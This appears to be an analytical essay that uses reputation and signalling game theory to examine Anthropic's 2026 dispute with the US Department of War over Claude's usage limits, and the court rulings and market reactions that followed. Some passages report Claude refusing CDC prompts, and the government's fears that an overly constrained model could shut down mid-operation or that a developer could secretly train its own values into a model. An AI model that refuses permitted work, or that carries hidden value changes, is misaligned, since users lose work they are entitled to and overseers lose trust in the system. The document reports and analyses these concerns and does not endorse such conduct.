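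US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without human control. In July 2025 the department nevertheless awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

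That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for the department's staff. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exclusions. Amodei argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law doesn't address, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

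In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, he told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

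Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even activity unrelated to defence. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. That morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, sent Anthropic new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

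### OpenAI's agreement and its amendment

Within hours of the announcements on 27 February, OpenAI said it had reached an agreement to supply models for the department's classified networks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement respected limits similar to Anthropic's on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But OpenAI's published contract language allowed all lawful purposes and tied these limits largely to existing laws and department policies. OpenAI said it would also keep control of its technical safeguards. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater".

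Critics pointed out that existing law permits the government to collect and analyse a lot of data about Americans. A few days later, Altman announced an amendment under which the department would not intentionally use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. He also said that intelligence agencies within the department could not use the systems without a separate change to the contract. He admitted that OpenAI had rushed the original announcement.

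The department therefore accepted some explicit limits from OpenAI within days of punishing Anthropic. This resembles the softer developer's gain in the model of linked disputes, but OpenAI may have won the amendment for other reasons. The department may have given up little by accepting the wording, and OpenAI's own staff and users were demanding changes. Outsiders also can't tell how the two companies' terms would differ in practice, because that depends on how officials interpret words such as "intentionally" in classified work.

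### Two rulings on two designations

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had misused a law about sabotage by adversaries to designate it. In her view, Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic's services and Michael's continued negotiations were hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

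The district court left the department free to choose another supplier. Judge Lin objected to the breadth of the punishment, which she described as an attempt to make "a public example" of Anthropic. She wrote that such an example works by deterring others, presumably other AI companies and defence contractors.

The other case, over a 2018 law on supply-chain security, went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial control over military technology during an active conflict.

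On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a security risk. It also rejected the claim of retaliation, concluding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that officials considered essential, not because the company supported regulating AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The ruling leaves Claude excluded from the department's supply chain, even though Anthropic won the parallel case.

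On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open on 20 November, when Samuel Morse predicted in Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

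### The case for a predictable supplier

The government's strongest argument is that a military that plans around an AI model needs to know the model will work in an emergency, and a supplier's reputation for refusing gives it reason to doubt this. The argument doesn't depend on Anthropic being hostile. The appeals court's majority took the concern seriously, referring to the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

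Even a small risk of refusal could justify choosing another supplier. Suppose Claude is worth 10 to the department and a rival model is worth 9, and a refusal by either in the middle of an operation would reduce that value by 1,000. The department should then choose the rival if Claude's risk of such a refusal exceeds the rival's by more than one in a thousand.

Officials could point to more than one occasion when Claude had declined tasks from government users. In 2025 it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the exclusions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too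 little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

Other parts of the government's case were weaker. Michael's original memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The government's lawyers stopped relying on that warning after Anthropic showed that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The two exclusions were also only contract terms. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the exclusions.

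The lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral judgements into a future model. The department tests each new model before installing it, which reduces this risk, but no test can cover every situation. The same concern applies to any developer whose models are too complex to inspect fully, including OpenAI. It may be a reason not to buy from Anthropic, but it hardly explains why a military contractor shouldn't use Claude for unrelated work.

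In terms of the reputation models, a developer with a record of refusing requests however much it loses by doing so is attractive to a hospital that fears misuse of its data, but a liability to a ministry that intends to decide for itself which lawful uses are acceptable. A clearly written exclusion can reduce this conflict because the ministry knows the limit in advance and can plan around it. Michael's account of the December meeting matters because such planning is impossible if the ministry may have to negotiate the limit's meaning during an operation.

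### What happened to demand

Consumers reacted quickly. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that daily US downloads of the Claude app rose by 37% on 27 February and by another 51% on 28 February, roughly doubling in two days, TechCrunch reported. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on 28 February compared with the day before.

These percentages don't show how many people switched. Claude had far fewer users than ChatGPT, so a large percentage increase for Claude could mean a small number of new users. People may also delete an app but keep their subscription and use the website, or download an app and never open it again.

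The later evidence doesn't settle how long the effect lasted. Government lawyers cited April and June reports of Anthropic's growing revenue to argue that the designation hadn't harmed the company. Judge Lin gave this little weight because her order had suspended most of the measures since March. The revenue growth also doesn't show that the new users stayed, since much of it could have come from businesses that would have bought Claude anyway. To find out, researchers would need to compare the share of people who joined that weekend and were still using or paying for Claude months later with the same share for people who joined in an ordinary week.

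Several other things could have raised downloads at the same time:

- Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl earlier in February and had released new models that month.
- The president's attack put the company's name in front of many people who had never heard of Claude.
- An app that climbs the download charts attracts more downloads because of its position.
- Some users were protesting against OpenAI or the Trump administration, and might have chosen any prominent rival.

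The timing helps separate some of these causes. OpenAI announced its agreement late on 27 February, so the announcement can't explain most of that day's increase in Claude downloads. It could explain much of the next day's increase, and probably most of the rise in ChatGPT uninstalls. Comparing Claude with Google's Gemini would also help. If users mainly wanted to leave OpenAI, Gemini should have gained too, but if they were rewarding the refusal, most of the gains should have gone to Claude.

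More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with fears or doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

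Anthropic would struggle to replace losses of that size with consumer subscriptions. At $20 a month, a subscriber brings in $240 a year. Anthropic would need about 417,000 additional subscribers to replace $100 million a year, the highest annual average its agreement with the department could have been worth, and more than eight million to replace $2 billion. These figures compare revenue rather than profit and leave out businesses that might choose Anthropic because it refused.

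### How well the models fit

The trust game predicts that a refusal attracts customers who value it. The rise in downloads is consistent with this, but the game leaves out a requester that can frighten other customers away. Suppose the ministry punishes a refusal by driving off a share *g* of the developer's customers. A developer that always refuses then earns 2(1 − *g*) per period, while one that always grants requests earns 1. If *g* is above one half, even a very patient developer does better by granting. Hegseth's order to contractors was an attempt to raise *g*. Judge Lin suspended the order, which reduced the business that Anthropic, and possibly other developers, would lose by refusing.

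The government's conduct fits the deterrence game better with the roles reversed, so that the department is the long-lived player and each AI supplier decides whether to ask for restrictions. By punishing Anthropic, the department lost a model that Hegseth had praised, but it may have discouraged other suppliers from making similar demands. If the department faces five suppliers in turn, the game predicts that the first will not ask if it sees just over a 3% chance that the department is tough. Trade associations told the district court that their members feared similar treatment, and the CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that the appeals ruling had made contractors more uncertain. OpenAI's amendment suggests that the punishment did not fully deter other suppliers.

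A developer has reason to concede to a threat only if conceding would avert the punishment, and the government partly undermined that reason. Trump announced his ban before the deadline had passed, and the government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might alter its models whatever the contract said. Judge Lin took this argument as an admission that accepting the terms would not have protected the company. A supplier that believes conceding won't protect it has less reason to concede next time.

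The government also kept dealing with a company that Trump had said it would "not do business with" again. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency was already using it. The court's suspension of the ban allowed this but didn't require it. Other suppliers may conclude that a sufficiently capable model gives its developer some protection.

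A war of attrition describes the months of negotiation reasonably well. Neither side gave way on the central issue, although delay hurt both. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, so if it is a committed type, its commitment is narrow. The standard model fits the ending less well because it allows only a concession or a permanent deadlock. The department could turn to OpenAI, punish Anthropic and keep bargaining with it at the same time.

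Michael was drafting a compromise while Hegseth was publicly ruling one out, which is also hard to explain if the government acts as a single player with one type. Perhaps the department wanted a public victory followed by a quiet deal, as Judge Lin thought plausible, or perhaps its officials disagreed. Anthropic would learn different things about future negotiations in each case.

One refusal is also weak evidence of how often Anthropic would refuse. If it had only a 5% chance of refusing a demand like this one, outsiders would still see a refusal one time in 20. The case is therefore strong evidence only against the view that Anthropic would almost never refuse the government. Whether it should improve the company's reputation much beyond that depends on whether refusing really hurt the company. The record is also selective, because the public heard of this dispute after private negotiations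 failed. If Anthropic or another developer had quietly accepted the same terms, there might have been no lawsuit, leaked memo or surge in downloads to study.

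## When payoffs are not common knowledge

In the game with 20 requesters, a 1% chance that the developer was the committed type kept 14 of them away. The game assumed that every requester put exactly 1% on that type, knew what a strategic developer would earn, and knew that all the others did too. Milgrom and Roberts state this kind of assumption explicitly. Their entrants don't know which kind of firm they face, but the possible kinds, the probability of each and the range of possible payoffs are all common knowledge.

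The standard models therefore assume common knowledge of almost everything except the developer's payoffs. Among real audiences, much less is common knowledge. A ministry, a hospital and a journalist may disagree about how much a company lost by refusing, why it would accept that loss, and how other people interpret the refusal.

### A fact that everyone knows privately

Milgrom and Roberts show in an appendix that deterrence can work even when everybody knows the incumbent is not a predator. Their example has two entrants. In the version here, an early requester and a late requester play the deterrence game with one developer, with the probabilities changed to suit that game's payoffs.

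| Situation | Probability | What the late requester knows |
|---|---|---|
| The developer is committed | 50% | Not sure of the developer's type |
| The developer is strategic | 40% | Not sure of the developer's type |
| The developer is strategic | 10% | Knows that it is strategic |

The early requester always knows which situation it is in. The developer knows its own type but not whether the late requester knows it.

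Suppose the situation in the last row holds, so all three players know that the developer is strategic. If the early requester asks, the developer thinks there is an 80% chance (40/50) that the late requester is still unsure. Granting the request would remove that uncertainty, the late requester would ask too, and the developer would earn 0 in total. If the developer refuses, an unsure late requester still thinks there is a 56% chance (50/90) that the developer is committed and stays away, which is worth 2 to the developer. Refusing therefore earns −1 + 0.8 × 2 = 0.6 on average. The early requester can work this out, so it doesn't ask.

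So the early requester stays away even though it knows the developer is strategic and the developer knows that it knows. Deterrence works because the developer is unsure about someone else. Kreps and Wilson extend this idea, which they credit to Milgrom. A store may know that every entrant knows it is weak and still fight early on, so that later entrants think the store is unsure what they know.

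None of these players would learn anything new about the developer's type from a public announcement that it is strategic, but the announcement would end the deterrence. Both requesters would ask and get what they wanted. A published memo admitting that the developer would give way for enough money would therefore harm it more than a rumour to the same effect that reached each requester separately.

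### The e-mail game

Private messages are a poor way to create common knowledge. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed this with a game about e-mail, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* restates the game with numbers. The version below uses those probabilities but changes the story to a boycott.

A hospital and a bank both want to leave a developer that has made a concession, but only if they leave together. Leaving is worth 2 to each if there was a concession and both leave, and −4 otherwise. Staying is worth 0. Each should therefore leave only if it thinks the other is at least two thirds likely to leave too.

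The chance of a concession is 49%, and only the hospital can discover one. If it does, its computer automatically e-mails the bank, the bank's computer confirms, the hospital's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. After a concession, the computers send 100 messages on average.

If the bank receives nothing, it is about 99% sure that there was no concession, so it stays. If the hospital has sent one message and received no reply, either its message got lost (1%) or the bank's confirmation did (0.99%). The hospital therefore thinks it slightly more likely than not that the bank has heard nothing and will stay, so the hospital stays too.

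A bank that has received one message but no answer to its confirmation knows about the concession. But its confirmation probably got lost, and in that case the hospital is in the position just described and stays, so the bank stays too. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. Even after 100 messages, when each side knows that the other knows, and so on for dozens of layers, neither leaves. If a newspaper had reported the concession to both at once, they could have left together.

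Few people reason through dozens of layers, and the result depends on each customer being sure that the other does. Suppose 34% of customers simply leave once they learn of a concession. The hospital then leaves if the confirmation arrived, and otherwise leaves 34% of the time. A careful bank that has received one message can therefore expect the hospital to leave with a probability of about 67%, which is just enough for the bank to leave as well. Small doubts about how others reason can thus restore a boycott that had failed because customers were slightly unsure what the others knew.

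The boycotts in the trust game work only if enough customers leave. A report that all customers read, and know the others have read, is therefore more dangerous to a developer than a private warning to each of them.

### What outsiders think a refusal cost

How much a refusal improves a developer's reputation depends on how likely a strategic developer was to refuse, which depends on the cost of refusing. Suppose refusing would bring a strategic developer some later benefit, which outsiders think is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A strategic developer refuses if the benefit exceeds the cost. The developer's reputation starts at 10%.

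| What outsiders think refusing cost | Chance that a strategic developer refuses | Reputation after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 11% |
| 5 | 50% | 18% |
| 9 | 10% | 53% |
| 10 or more | 0% | 100% |

The developer made the same refusal in every row. An outsider who thinks the cost was equally likely to be 1 or 9 ends up at 18%. Two outsiders who both started at 10% can end up at 11% and 53% after reading the same news, because the first believes the cost was 1 and the second believes it was 9.

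The cost of a refusal also affects what outsiders should expect next. If the later benefit stays the same, a developer of any type that refused at a cost of 9 will refuse any request that costs less, so its refusal protects it against smaller requests. After a refusal that cost only 1, a strategic developer has just a 56% chance of refusing a request that costs 5, so a low-cost refusal does little to protect it against larger requests.

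The value of a lost contract is a poor measure of what the refusal cost the developer. The contract might have earned little profit. The developer might have expected a rival to win it anyway, or might have lacked the computing power to serve another large customer. The $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's agreement with the Department of War also excludes any later business the agreement might have led to.

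Refusing also costs a rich company less than a poor one, because the rich company can wait longer for the benefits. Suppose 5% of developers are committed, 35% are strategic and rich, and 60% are strategic and poor. Of the strategic developers, only the rich ones can afford to refuse a certain request. An outsider who sees a developer refuse, but knows nothing about its finances, should raise the probability that it is committed from 5% to 12.5% (5/40). The remaining 87.5% is the probability that it is strategic and rich.

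If committed developers make up the same 5% but are all known to have ample cash, an outsider who has read the accounts starts with a 12.5% estimate (5/40) that the developer is committed, and a refusal doesn't change it. If they are all known to be short of cash instead, the outsider starts at 7.7% (5/65), and a refusal proves commitment. A refusal is therefore most convincing when the company can barely afford it, though that company may not survive long enough to refuse again.

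### Companies that turned down rescue money

There is a close comparison in financial markets, where companies in trouble sometimes refuse government money to show they don't need it. *Bailout Stigma* (Che, Choe and Rhee, 2022) models firms that privately know how good their assets are and must sell some to pay for new investments. The government offers to buy assets in the first of two periods. In the second, private buyers can see which firms accepted and pay those firms less because they infer their assets are worse.

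If the offer is generous enough, there is an equilibrium in which firms with good assets turn it down and sell at a better price later. A more generous offer attracts more of the weak firms, which raises the average asset value of the firms that refuse. In a much simpler case, suppose asset values are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and a firm accepts any offer above the value of its assets. Firms that refuse an offer of 3 have assets worth 6.5 on average, and firms that refuse an offer of 6 have assets worth 8 on average. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that turns down an unusually lucrative contract reveals more about itself than one that turns down an ordinary contract.

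Che and colleagues cite press reports that Ford refused US rescue loans in 2008 so that it could present itself as the healthiest carmaker in Detroit. They also cite research in which limits on executive pay made companies reluctant to accept government money. A bank's refusal could therefore mean that it was financially sound, that its managers wanted to avoid limits on their pay, or both.

A refusal can tell a company's lenders about its finances even if it reveals nothing about its principles. A hospital choosing an AI supplier may want to know about both. It may be enough for a one-year contract that the developer can afford to keep refusing, but if the hospital expects to use the system for 15 years, it matters much more whether the developer would still refuse after its money ran short.

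If a government forced every AI developer to accept the same terms, outsiders could no longer learn anything about a developer from its acceptance. For a similar reason, in October 2008 the US Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, pressed the heads of the nine largest banks to join the rescue programme together, so that joining wouldn't mark any of them as weak.

### Customers who care how dangerous the model is

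So far, customers have cared only about whether the developer refuses. A hospital may also care about something the developer knows but the hospital doesn't, such as how easily the model leaks data by accident. Pei (2020), in *Reputation Effects under Interdependent Values*, studies this problem with a firm whose customers care about both its effort and its hidden quality. The table adapts his example, replacing high effort with refusing and high quality with a safe model. The developer's payoff comes first.

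| | Safe model, customer entrusts | Safe model, customer holds back | Dangerous model, customer entrusts | Dangerous model, customer holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The developer refuses** | 1, 1 | −1, 0 | 2/3, −1 | −4/3, 0 |
| **The developer grants** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

Customers see every past refusal and concession, but not how earlier customers fared. They should trust only a developer that probably has a safe model and will probably refuse. Refusing lowers the developer's payoff by 1 if its model is safe and by 4/3 if its model is dangerous.

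If customers initially think the model is more likely to be safe than dangerous, reputation works much as before. As long as customers think the developer might be committed to refusing, a very patient developer can count on a payoff of nearly 1 with a safe model and nearly 2/3 with a dangerous one. A developer loses less by refusing when its model is safe, so if strategic developers with dangerous models always refuse, those with safe models do too. Customers who have seen only refusals therefore never come to think the model is probably dangerous.

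The outcome changes if customers start out pessimistic. Suppose only 30% of models are safe and committed types are very rare. Pei proves that a patient developer's behaviour is then the same in every equilibrium. The developer of a safe model always refuses. The developer of a dangerous model chooses at random at the start, with about a 43% chance of always refusing and a 57% chance of always granting. After the first refusal, half of the remaining developers have safe models, and customers are indifferent between entrusting and holding back.

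Customers then entrust in about two thirds of periods, with later periods weighted less. At that rate, a dangerous developer earns 0 whether it refuses or grants requests. A safe developer that refuses every request earns about 1/3, compared with 1 if customers knew its model was safe.

Developers of dangerous models may instead lose less by refusing than developers of safe ones. A company whose model could help someone build a weapon has more to fear from granting a request than one whose model would give useless advice. Suppose 60% of models are safe, developers of dangerous models refuse 90% of the time, and developers of safe ones refuse half the time. After a refusal, the chance that the model is safe falls from 60% to about 45%.

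The developer then has to choose between looking lax and looking dangerous. Pei shows that this conflict can keep even a very patient developer below its commitment payoff when customers' best response to refusals depends on the hidden fact and committed types are rare enough. This doesn't happen in every equilibrium or for every set of payoffs, but because it can happen, the guarantee that Fudenberg and Levine proved for customers who care only about the developer's actions doesn't extend to this case.

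It is hard to say which case fits AI better. A company with accurate filters can refuse harmful requests without annoying many legitimate users, so a careful developer loses less by refusing. Fear of liability has the opposite effect. Independent tests of the model would make the question less important, because customers could learn about the danger directly instead of inferring it from refusals.

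### Audiences that start from different beliefs

The limit of six requests for a developer with a reputation of 1% doesn't require every customer to start at 1%. Suppose one third of the trust game's customers start at 10%, one third at 1% and one third at one in a million. If customers within each group also share a view of how a strategic developer behaves, a developer that always refuses can lose the first group's business for at most 3 periods, the second's for at most 6 and the third's for at most 19.

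Outsiders also do not have to predict the strategic developer's behaviour correctly, as they would in an equilibrium. Wolitzky notes that the payoff guarantee holds if outsiders respond sensibly to some view of what a strategic developer would do, and the strategic developer responds sensibly to them. He cites Watson's *A 'Reputation' Refinement without Equilibrium* (1993) and a 1997 paper by Battigalli and Watson. This makes the result more plausible for a new industry, where nobody has had long to learn how the others behave.

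Unlimited disagreement does break the guarantee. Imagine a thousand requesters who each assign a 1% probability to the developer being the committed type. Each is also convinced that a strategic developer would refuse everyone before them but grant their request. They all ask, and the developer refuses them all. None learns anything from the earlier refusals, because they expected either type of developer to refuse those requests. The example is far-fetched, but a milder version is common enough. A large government, for instance, may think that the refusals other customers received have no bearing on its own request.

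Some people may also be certain that any company will give in if offered enough. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, so no number of refusals will persuade them. If they make up one third of the customers in the trust game and always hold back, a developer that convinces everyone else averages at most 1.33 by always refusing, compared with 1 for granting every request. If they make up half, always refusing earns it no more than granting every request.

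### Choosing the doubt to fit the conclusion

Kreps and Wilson suspected that an analyst could get almost any result from a long game by choosing what the players were unsure about, and they thought game theory offered no help in making that choice. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a version of this conjecture in 1986. Their theorem, as Wolitzky explains it, covers any outcome that gives each long-lived player more than an equilibrium of the single encounter would. If the game is long enough and each player has a small chance of being a suitably chosen committed type, some equilibrium comes close to that outcome.

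Suppose a hospital plays the trust game with one developer for a known number of periods. Each side has a 1% chance of being a type that follows an agreed pattern until either side departs from it. After a departure, a developer of this type grants every request, and a hospital of this type always holds back. The pattern could be that the developer always refuses and the hospital always entrusts, which earns the developer 2 and the hospital 3 per period.

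A strategic developer with *T* periods left gets at most 3 + (*T* − 1) by granting a request, because the hospital holds back from then on. If it sticks to the pattern and the hospital is the committed type, it earns 2*T*. If the hospital is strategic, the worst it can expect is 0 now and 1 in every later period. Sticking to the pattern is therefore better if

0.01 × 2*T* + 0.99 × (*T* − 1) > *T* + 2,

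which is true when *T* is at least 300. The hospital needs only about 100 periods to have a similar reason. Both sides therefore follow the pattern until at most 299 periods remain, which is less than 1% of a game that lasts 30,000 periods.

The same method supports other patterns. If the types instead expect the developer to refuse every second request while the hospital always entrusts, the developer averages 2.5 and the hospital 1.5. Strategic players will follow that pattern too, except in a final stretch. An analyst could therefore predict constant refusals or frequent concessions by changing what the players think about an improbable type. Choosing between these predictions for real developers would require evidence about which types people consider possible, and customer surveys might provide some.

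### Which predictions survive small errors

Analysts can also get the players' beliefs slightly wrong. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, ask which predictions would hold despite such mistakes. Their answer uses rationalizable strategies, those left after repeatedly eliminating every strategy that isn't a best response to any belief about the remaining strategies.

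A prediction survives all small errors about players' beliefs only if it is true of every rationalizable strategy. If several actions are rationalizable, a slight change in beliefs can make any one of them the only rationalizable choice. In the e-mail game, for example, leaving and staying are both rationalizable when both customers have read about a concession in the newspaper. If they learn of it through slightly unreliable e-mail instead, only staying is rationalizable. A different small change could make leaving the only rationalizable choice.

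This weakens predictions that depend on ruling out strange equilibria, as Kreps and Wilson do when they assume that fighting never makes a store look weaker. Long games have the same problem. In *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz show that for any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it can secure alone, there are slightly different beliefs under which those payoffs are the only rationalizable ones. This holds even if the players believe that the discount factor and the structure of the repeated game are common knowledge.

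The 2007 theorem assumes that the possible payoffs are rich enough, which essentially means dropping every shared assumption about payoffs. *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* argues that this is often needlessly demanding. Some facts about AI developers are close to common knowledge. For example, everyone knows that developers need money to train models, and knows that everyone else knows it too. Predictions that rely only on facts like these may be safer than the theorem suggests.

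Weinstein and Yildiz's *Reputation without Commitment in Finitely-Repeated Games* (2012) shows that for any committed type, one can construct a rational "twin" that behaves the same way because of unusual beliefs about its payoffs. A developer that refuses because it wrongly expects ruinous lawsuits could look the same as one that refuses on principle. In a 2016 supplement, Weinstein and Yildiz add that data on how people play could hardly distinguish the two explanations. The difference may not matter to customers until a court ruling shows the developer that its fears were exaggerated, since it might then stop refusing.

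The construction works only if the twins are unsure of their own payoffs and the possible payoffs vary a good deal. Suppose it is common knowledge that every payoff in a finite trust game differs from the original table by less than 0.5. Every possible developer then still does better by granting in the last period, so customers hold back, and backward induction works as it did for Selten. Vague uncertainty about a developer's costs therefore can't support a reputation in a finite game unless outsiders think it possible that the developer would actually prefer to refuse.

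Not every model requires that preference to be permanent or absolute. *Trust and betrayals* (Pei, 2021) studies a patient player who wants to win the trust of short-lived opponents but can gain by betraying them. The player has no committed types to imitate. The game has no known last period, which leaves more room to reward good behaviour.

### How much doubt the payoff guarantee can tolerate

Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee is a partial answer to the objection that anything can happen, because it doesn't depend on a complete list of types. Suppose outsiders put 1% on a developer that always refuses, 30% on one that refuses only small requests, 20% on one that grants every tenth request, and the rest on the strategic type. Each refusal still at least doubles the probability they assign to the always-refusing type, so a developer that always refuses receives at most six requests, as before.

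Wolitzky treats Fudenberg and Maskin's carefully chosen types as a special case. He argues that most sets of types, such as those with a wide range of commitments, still give precise payoff predictions.

The guarantee limits the number of costly refusals but not their size. In the example above, the developer that refuses everything and the one that refuses only small requests both refuse every small request, so those refusals don't help outsiders tell the two apart. Even after a thousand of them, outsiders would still think the second type 30 times as likely as the first. All six requests the developer has to refuse at a loss could therefore be large contracts. If each refusal cost 50 instead of 1, six of them could bankrupt it.

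A developer also has to know that the guarantee applies to it. If it wrongly thinks that outsiders put zero probability on a committed type, it will see no point in refusing, even though refusing would have benefited it. And the guarantee assumes short-lived audiences. Wolitzky describes a 1997 result by Cripps and Thomas about two equally patient players who both get a payoff of 1 if they choose a certain action together and 0 otherwise. Even though each might be committed to that action, there are equilibria in which both get almost nothing.

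### What disclosure could settle

Publishing the value of refused contracts would help outsiders judge what a refusal cost. In the example with costs from 1 to 10, an outsider who couldn't tell a cost of 1 from a cost of 9 ended at 18%. A reliable figure would move that outsider to 11% or 53%. The most useful figure would be expected profit, along with the developer's estimate of its chances of winning the contract. An auditor would have to check both, because any company can gain by exaggerating what it gave up.

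If auditors could check what each refusal cost the developer, a rule requiring disclosure of refusals might be unnecessary. Developers whose refusals were expensive would publish the cost, and outsiders would assume that any unpublished cost was low. But developers gain nothing by publishing their concessions, so outsiders would still not know how often a developer had accepted similar offers.

The internal cost of a policy is harder to measure but may be more informative, because it recurs. A safety filter might cost a company 0.1% of its revenue or 5%, depending on how many legitimate users it drives away. If customers knew that a company had kept a filter for three years at a cost of 5% of revenue, they would have better evidence of its commitment than a single refused contract. But requesters would see the same figure. A government, for example, could use it to estimate how much pressure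 the company had already endured and what kind of offer might change its mind.

Information about ownership would help outsiders estimate a developer's patience. Customers can't observe how heavily the developer discounts the future, but they could learn whether its main investors plan to sell their shares within two years and whether they can replace the management. Customers could also learn whether an owner sells to the ministry making the request, which would reveal part of the larger game that Milgrom and Roberts thought a firm might be playing.

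None of this would show why a developer refused. A company that acts on principle and one that overestimates its legal risks could publish identical accounts. Even a company's leaders may not know what they would do if someone offered ten times as much. Accounts also can't convince someone who is certain that every company has a price. That person will conclude only that nobody has offered enough yet.

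A developer can't fully disclose how dangerous its model is either, because it doesn't know everything the model can do. Secrecy laws would keep many defence contracts out of any public register. Where facts can be published, a register open to everyone would do more to make them common knowledge than separate briefings for regulators and large customers, because each reader would know that the others could see the same figures. This wouldn't always help the developer. If the register showed that its refusals had never cost it much, requesters who had privately suspected this would learn that others could see it too.
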